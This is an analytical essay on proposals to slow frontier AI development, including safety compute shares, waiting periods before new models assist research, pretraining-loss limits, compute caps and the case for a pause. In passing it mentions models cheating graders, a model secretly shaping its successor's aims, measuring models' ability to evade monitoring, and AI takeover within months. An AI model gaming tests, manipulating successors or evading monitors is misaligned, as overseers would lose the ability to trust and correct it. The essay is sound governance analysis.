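A pledge to achieve a specific result is easier to check than a pledge to spend a share of resources on safety. Outsiders can judge whether an automated system found better jailbreaks than people did without first deciding which of Anthropic's projects count as safety research. Pledging results works best when a company knows in advance what success would look like. Nobody can yet describe a finished solution to alignment in that way, so alignment research may be the work that most needs a guaranteed budget.

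### A hundred engineers

Anthropic also announced plans in November 2026 to reassign more than 100 additional engineers to its safety team, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*. But Constantin described the company as already moving them. This difference matters for judging Anthropic's record, because OpenAI's experience shows that an announced allocation can be far from complete.

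The number means little without the size of the workforce. A hundred engineers are 10 percent of a research staff of 1,000 but only 2 percent of a staff of 5,000. If they join the safety team and its compute stays the same, each researcher will have less to work with, and the team could end up short of compute, as Leike's was. The move may have been easier than usual because Anthropic was delaying pretraining of its next model by six weeks, so some engineers probably had less to do. It will be a better sign if they are still working on safety once training resumes.

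Anthropic reported fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a separate count for open-source software. Anthropic had identified 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and could confirm that 629 of these flaws, or about 12 percent, had patches. Anthropic can order fixes to its own systems but depends on other people to patch open-source projects. Extra compute can therefore greatly increase the number of flaws a company finds without making software safer at the same rate.

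### What counts as safety work

The main objection to promising a share of resources to safety is that nobody has a reliable way to decide which work counts as safety. In 2023, OpenAI described reinforcement learning from human feedback as one of its current alignment techniques. In this technique, people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. It also helped turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for. More recently, OpenAI has been training its models not to cheat by exploiting weaknesses in the tests that grade them. Such cheating is a safety problem, but it also makes a coding agent a worse product.

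Security work is also hard to classify. Deutscher reports that Anthropic is replacing some third-party software with its own code to make its model weights harder to steal, but engineers might want to do this anyway for speed or reliability. If a company counted only work it would not do for commercial reasons, the share of its resources counted as safety would fall as customers came to demand safer products, even if it was doing more to protect the public.

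This problem underlies Cotra's doubts about auditing compliance with a law that reserved half of all compute for safety. Few people have the technical knowledge the auditors would need, and many of them work for the companies. A company far below the required share would have an enormous incentive to relabel its projects as safety work.

Relabelling could also undermine a pledge to raise the safety share gradually. A company might use 6 percent of its research compute for work that almost everyone would call safety, 14 percent for mixed projects and 80 percent for work that only improves capabilities. It could then report a safety share anywhere between 6 and 20 percent. If it started at 6 percent and promised to add 5 points a year, it could meet its first two steps by reclassifying mixed projects, without changing anyone's work.

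### What companies already count

Companies already measure much of what an auditor would need. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported how heavily its research staff used coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and one in ten was using more than $7,000 worth. For each day of human work, the research organisation got 3.1 eight-hour days of work from agents.

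A follow-up report in November put the median at $2,400 a day (OpenAI). The heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). OpenAI can evidently track its internal inference compute closely, the resource that Cotra most wants companies to give safety a larger share of. The rapid growth is another reason to promise a percentage rather than a fixed amount. A pledge of $600 worth of AI a day for each safety researcher would have matched the median in August but been only a quarter of the median in the November report.

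The September report divides the agents' work into six phases of research, from deciding what to study to communicating the results, but doesn't separate safety work from capabilities work. Making that distinction would be easy for some projects and hard for others. An agent that repairs a computing cluster, for example, helps every experiment that runs there. The company could treat such work as overhead and count a share of it as safety work, based on how much of the cluster's use goes to safety projects.

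Companies can classify compute by purpose, and OpenAI has already done so for some of its own. It wrote that most of the computing power for reinforcement learning on its Astra models between 20 July and 6 August went to runs intended to test safety and security improvements. An outsider should check such classifications, because these runs were training experiments on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company might have learned something from them about improving those models.

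The same report measures what happens to compute that a safety rule frees up. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra on 7 August, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra models fell by 59.2 percent. Researchers found other uses for the chips, and the amount going to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had used about a quarter of the total before the restriction, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI concludes that debates about slowing AI should also consider where restricted compute goes. A company that wants a pause to benefit safety research needs to reserve the compute for it in advance.

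OpenAI's new monitoring system shows one way to do that. Its 20 percent overhead is a share of the inference being monitored, not of all the company's compute, so it is not comparable to the 2023 pledge. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI did not disclose how much of its compute the system covers. If the monitored work took a tenth of the company's compute, monitoring would take about 2 percent. But the amount rises automatically as agents do more of this work. It also rises as models improve, because monitoring is compulsory for training and tests that involve tools once a model reaches a certain capability. Unlike the Superalignment team, the safety staff do not have to ask for the compute every quarter.

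Other kinds of safety research have no such natural ratio, so a company would still need a budget and somebody to check it. Checking is somewhat easier for a ramp than for a law requiring half, because a ramp depends on changes in the share. If a company always counts half of its mixed projects as safety, its reported share may be wrong, but the yearly change will be about right as long as the proportion of mixed work stays steady. The company could publish its definitions before the first step and keep them fixed. Embedded evaluators could then concentrate on new projects and on old ones that had been reclassified.

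## How much time gradual slowing buys

A company could take every safety step it promised and still act too slowly. If AI speeds up its own development, models may go from useful to uncontrollable before the company takes its next step. Supporters of speed limits hope to make that transition take longer, and forecasters have begun to estimate how much time the limits would add.

### How far AI already speeds up its own development

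The Straits Times reported that METR's November 2026 assessment found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That is well short of the tenfold speed-up in Cotra's fast take-off, but at that pace a ramp by date rises only about half as much over the amount of progress that used to take a year.

People disagree about the cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they were not good enough. Anthropic's similar acceleration came in late 2025, so it may just have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a sudden jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times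 the earlier rate, fits the data quite well. That would mean AI help has had a moderate effect. Neither critic could see the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

OpenAI's figures look more dramatic. The company published the pretraining loss of 13 models on its own held-out code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then got the gains from two years of ordinary human research at once. That would produce the same acceleration without much help from AI, and the faster trend would end once OpenAI had caught up.

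A schedule based on dates falls behind when progress speeds up, whatever the cause. The cause matters more for rules that restrict the use of AI in research, because they slow only the part of progress that AI contributes. If AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, banning it from research altogether would roughly halve that pace, so a milestone one year away would move to two years away. A rule that only makes researchers use a slightly older model must cause a much shorter delay today, though the delay would grow as AI took over the work.

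### Waiting before a new model joins the research

Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a broad spectrum of activities, from using AI to filter data to letting models build their successors without human understanding. He wants the law to draw a line between those extremes. For an initial 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future models' capabilities. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially, according to the passage Häggström quotes. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic's voluntary version is much shorter, at 14 days, and exempts safety research.

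The total delay differs from the length of each wait because researchers keep working in the meantime. Gould and Bostock added the rule to the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by about 37. The effect is small because researchers use the best AI model that has finished its wait, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

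In his first essay on pacing, Amodei hoped for "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities. Gould and Bostock point out that 126 days falls far short of that.

Lifland reports similar results from the same forecasting model, with earlier milestones. A wait of 60 to 90 days delays full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait delays them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These estimates assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. He also stresses that the results vary widely around the medians.

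Häggström made a much simpler calculation. He assumed that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the point of no return, and that all progress stops during each 14-day wait. The six waits then add up to a delay of 84 days. Gould and Bostock's figure is less than half of that because they assume researchers keep working during the waits.

### What the estimate depends on

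A small calculation shows which assumptions matter. Suppose AI does all the research, and the speed of progress is proportional to the ability of the best model that may take part. Without a wait, ability doubles every *D* days. With a wait of *L* days it doubles every *D′* days, and the permitted model is *L*/*D′* doublings behind the newest one. Research therefore runs 2^(*L*/*D′*) times slower than the newest model would allow, which gives

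*D′* = *D* × 2^(*L*/*D′*).

For example, if ability would otherwise double every 30 days, a 60-day wait lengthens the doubling time to 60 days, since 30 × 2¹ = 60. The table shows the total delay in days once ability has doubled four times.

| Doubling time with no wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | Nine-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 days | 38 | 158 | 628 |
| 90 days | 37 | 142 | 500 |
| 30 days | 34 | 120 | 394 |

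Gould and Bostock's 37 and 126 days both fall within these ranges, although their forecasting model is far more detailed. The number of days gained depends on the length of the wait and the number of doublings ahead, and barely on how fast AI is improving. A forecaster who expects eight doublings before superintelligence should therefore expect about twice the delay.

A fixed waiting period slows a fast take-off proportionally more than a slow one. With a doubling time of 360 days, the four doublings take almost four years, and a 60-day wait adds 11 percent. With a doubling time of 30 days, they take only four months, and the wait extends that to eight. This partly answers the objection that gradual measures are too slow for recursive self-improvement, though eight months is still a short time to learn how to control a superintelligence.

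The formula's assumptions may make the wait look more effective than it is. If chips limit research more than ideas do, a better model adds less to research, and withholding it does little to slow a company. The formula also assumes that ability improves smoothly and that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might split a large improvement into several small ones that the rule doesn't cover.

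Progress in jumps could have the opposite effect. At the trend of about 29 points a year that dprkay takes from METR's graph, a model 60 days old is about 5 points behind on AECI, a capability index related to the ECI. But a major new model might be 10 points ahead of its predecessor on the day the company finishes it, and the company would withhold all 10 points during the wait.

The estimates also leave out a benefit unrelated to when superintelligence arrives. Under Anthropic's rule, safety researchers may use a new model immediately while capability researchers wait. Over six generations, a 60-day rule would give safety teams almost a year of sole use of the newest models. They could spend it testing the models, strengthening monitoring or repairing the company's security. How much they get done depends on their share of staff and compute, so a waiting period would work better in a company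 that was also raising that share.

The exemption is also a weakness, since a company could relabel a capability project as safety research and start it on the first day.

### Longer waits and waits that grow

Anthropic has said that its 14-day period may lengthen but has not said when. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal minimum that starts at 10 days and could rise to 90. One reason for a longer period is that more capable models may have faults that take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many copies work together or when a model has a long memory.

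The proposal is also stricter about what happens during the wait. The wait would start when a company sent an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. Until it ended, the company could use that checkpoint (a saved version of the model) only for safety testing and further training. Training would be allowed because blocking it would encourage companies to save fewer versions for testing and would let unused research pile up. The rule would cover a whole model family once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A company that wrongly claimed its model was exempt would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to stop a model that was already causing damage.

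These details close some loopholes, but someone would still have to set a test for "substantially more capable" and judge the results. Companies might also never make the later, costlier increases.

The AI Futures Project would start with a far longer wait. Under its rule, only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could conduct or assist AI research. At 29 points a year, such a model would be about 22 points behind on AECI, the same gap as between OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3, and researchers would notice the difference every day. In the simple calculation, the rule adds 13 to 21 months over four doublings, roughly the year or two that Amodei wanted.

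The group has other reasons for the rule besides buying time. A model that helps to build its successor might secretly shape the successor's aims to match its own, and the rule delays the use of models capable of this in research. The public would also get each model before the company's own researchers did, which reverses the usual order and gives society some warning. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have little to fear from the rule, since it would hardly slow progress if AI contributes little to research. A trigger commitment has a similar appeal, but this rule doesn't require anyone to test for a threshold.

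The nine-month rule is hard to enforce. Auditors would have to see what a model was doing to decide whether it counted as AI research, and they would need to know about all of a company's chips. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could evade almost any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on computers that nobody monitors effectively. A delay on internal use therefore requires the same kind of compute logging as a promised safety share.

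Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on compute for capability research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI self-improvement, by about a year. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare such caps with rules that keep newer models out of research. They find the two about equally good, slightly prefer caps, and would ideally combine them. The cap slows development immediately, while the restriction on newer models has more effect later.

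| Measure | Estimated delay | Milestone delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence |
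| 15 percent cap on capability compute | About a year | Intelligence explosion |

All of these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its forecasting model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The group also wants AI development to slow much more than it has. Its estimate for the six-week delay still explains why a decision that looked costly to Anthropic may have gained almost no time. The company's research continued, and Lifland expects it to recover nearly all of that time, though he thinks the forecasting model slightly understates the delay.

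### A staircase of limits

Waiting periods restrict which models do research, whereas Pachocki's common limits would restrict how good the next model may be. Companies could train a model below each pretraining loss limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

Loss has advantages for this purpose. Kaplan writes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and he calls it an excellent research tool. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has also remained informative while models outgrew many benchmarks. Since loss is a continuous number, companies could set as many steps as they liked.

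The steps would also respond to the speed of progress. If the loss limits were 0.05 apart, a company would take more than two years to get from one to the next at OpenAI's pace from 2022 to early 2026, but about four months at the pace since February. A calendar schedule agreed in 2025 would not have adjusted to this acceleration, while loss limits would have brought the next decision forward. The safety researchers would then have had to reach their milestone within those four months, or development would have stopped.

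Kaplan answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and describing three drawbacks. The most basic is that loss misses whatever a model learns in reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists his examples:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
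| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have allowed o3 and forbidden GPT-4.5, the weaker model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had almost the same loss while their scores rose from 130 to 140. These cases fit a broader pattern. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A loss limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed nearly everything else that made OpenAI's models more capable in that time.

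Companies could also manipulate the number. Kaplan says that how a company trains a model, and even the format of the evaluation, can change its loss. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never produces the letter Z would have an infinitely bad score on ordinary text, yet could be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but they would have more trouble with a company that changed how its model splits text into pieces, since it might have good reasons for the change. For now, each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not the values.

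Kaplan also worries that if a limit keeps companies from improving pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to make progress. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then help build still smarter ones without any company breaking the limit.

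The limits would also leave an overhang, because a company waiting at a limit would keep finding better pretraining methods that it could rush to use later. Larsen and colleagues still support the limits because they think a temporary delay is worth having unless the later rush does more harm than the delay did good. They would also like to restrict research into better pretraining methods.

Kaplan proposes combining measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also intends to share data with OpenAI and others. The combined measures would catch a model like o3, which a loss limit misses. But a model's ability to evade monitoring is far harder to measure than how well it predicts text, and the dispute over METR's findings shows how hard it is to tell how much AI has sped up research. Companies would also have to agree on what happens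 when one measure crosses its limit and the others do not.

Whatever the measure, each limit is a small trigger and has the same problems as other triggers. Somebody must decide whether a company has reached the milestone, and the company will want them to say yes because its next model depends on it. The evidence may be ambiguous, as it was when Anthropic tested whether its models could help with biological weapons. Small steps also don't guarantee short waits. If researchers cannot reach the first milestone for five years, the first limit becomes a five-year pause, and companies would have the same reasons to abandon it as Anthropic had to withdraw its promise.

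One advantage of a series of gradual limits over a single distant threshold is that companies would reach the first limit soon, perhaps within months, and would learn whether their rivals respected it before anyone faced the most dangerous step.

### The case for stopping now

Some critics of these schemes think companies should stop AI development rather than slow it. Häggström compares it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He argues that the driver should stop, because slowing to 50 would not make this safe, and he now thinks Amodei is offering something closer to 85. He also thinks Anthropic should not wait for competitors to agree, because a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, unconditionally.

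The metaphor assumes that there is a cliff and that slowing down doesn't help the driver see it. But slowing AI development does help if the risks become clearer with time, or if researchers use the time to get better at detecting them. The dispute is therefore largely about how quickly safety research progresses compared with capabilities.

Lifland writes that the AI Futures Project does not expect people to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence in another year or two, even with AI doing much of the safety research. Making the risk very small would take many years, longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. The group therefore wants a pause before negotiations, both to gain time and to show China that America is serious.

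Paul Christiano suggested a smoother ramp in 2023 but has since called for a pause. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said in November 2026 that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and that the pause should last until alignment and security were much better. If he is right about the timing, a ramp that takes two years to reach full strength would be too slow to help, and a 60-day wait would add perhaps four months.

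Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that a pause would also postpone great benefits, including the medical progress that drew him to the field. He also believes that companies can build AI safely and, with the right choices, make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this belief more than he argues for it. The criticism matters because the benefits of AI, and the advantage of getting it before China, are worth much less if the developer cannot control it.

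Competition from China is the strongest practical objection to a long unilateral stop. If American companies stopped development for a year and Chinese companies kept their present pace, the American companies would lose a lead of 6 to 12 months. The AI Futures Project replies that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and worse methods to steal. That would help, but Chinese researchers would still make some progress, and nobody knows whether an American pause would persuade their government to negotiate or to speed up.

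The objection is weaker against slowing down. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, not its few months' lead in research. A leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. By that estimate, American companies could cut their research speed almost in half and keep their lead. A year's work would then take nearly two, which again is about the time Amodei hoped to gain. The estimate would fail if China pooled its compute and American companies could not, or if export controls on chips broke down.

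In Gan's economic model, slower capability research gives safety research longer to prepare for each new ability, but people also spend longer living with each dangerous level of AI, a drawback that supporters of slowing rarely mention. When compute moves early from customer services to safety work, slowing capability research as well reduces the chance of catastrophe by less than one further percentage point. That supports raising safety's share over slowing capability research, provided that society is willing to give up enough customer services to supply the compute. The AI Futures Project seems to think alignment needs years of thought that no amount of compute can hurry, and anyone who thinks so would expect time to matter far more.

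Even advocates of stopping AI development may need ways to slow it gradually. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the AI Futures Project would want American companies to resume development as slowly as they could without losing. The companies would then need waiting periods, compute caps or staged limits, and auditors who knew how to check them. Lifland sees this as a point in favour of Anthropic's 14 days, since the company is at least getting practice.
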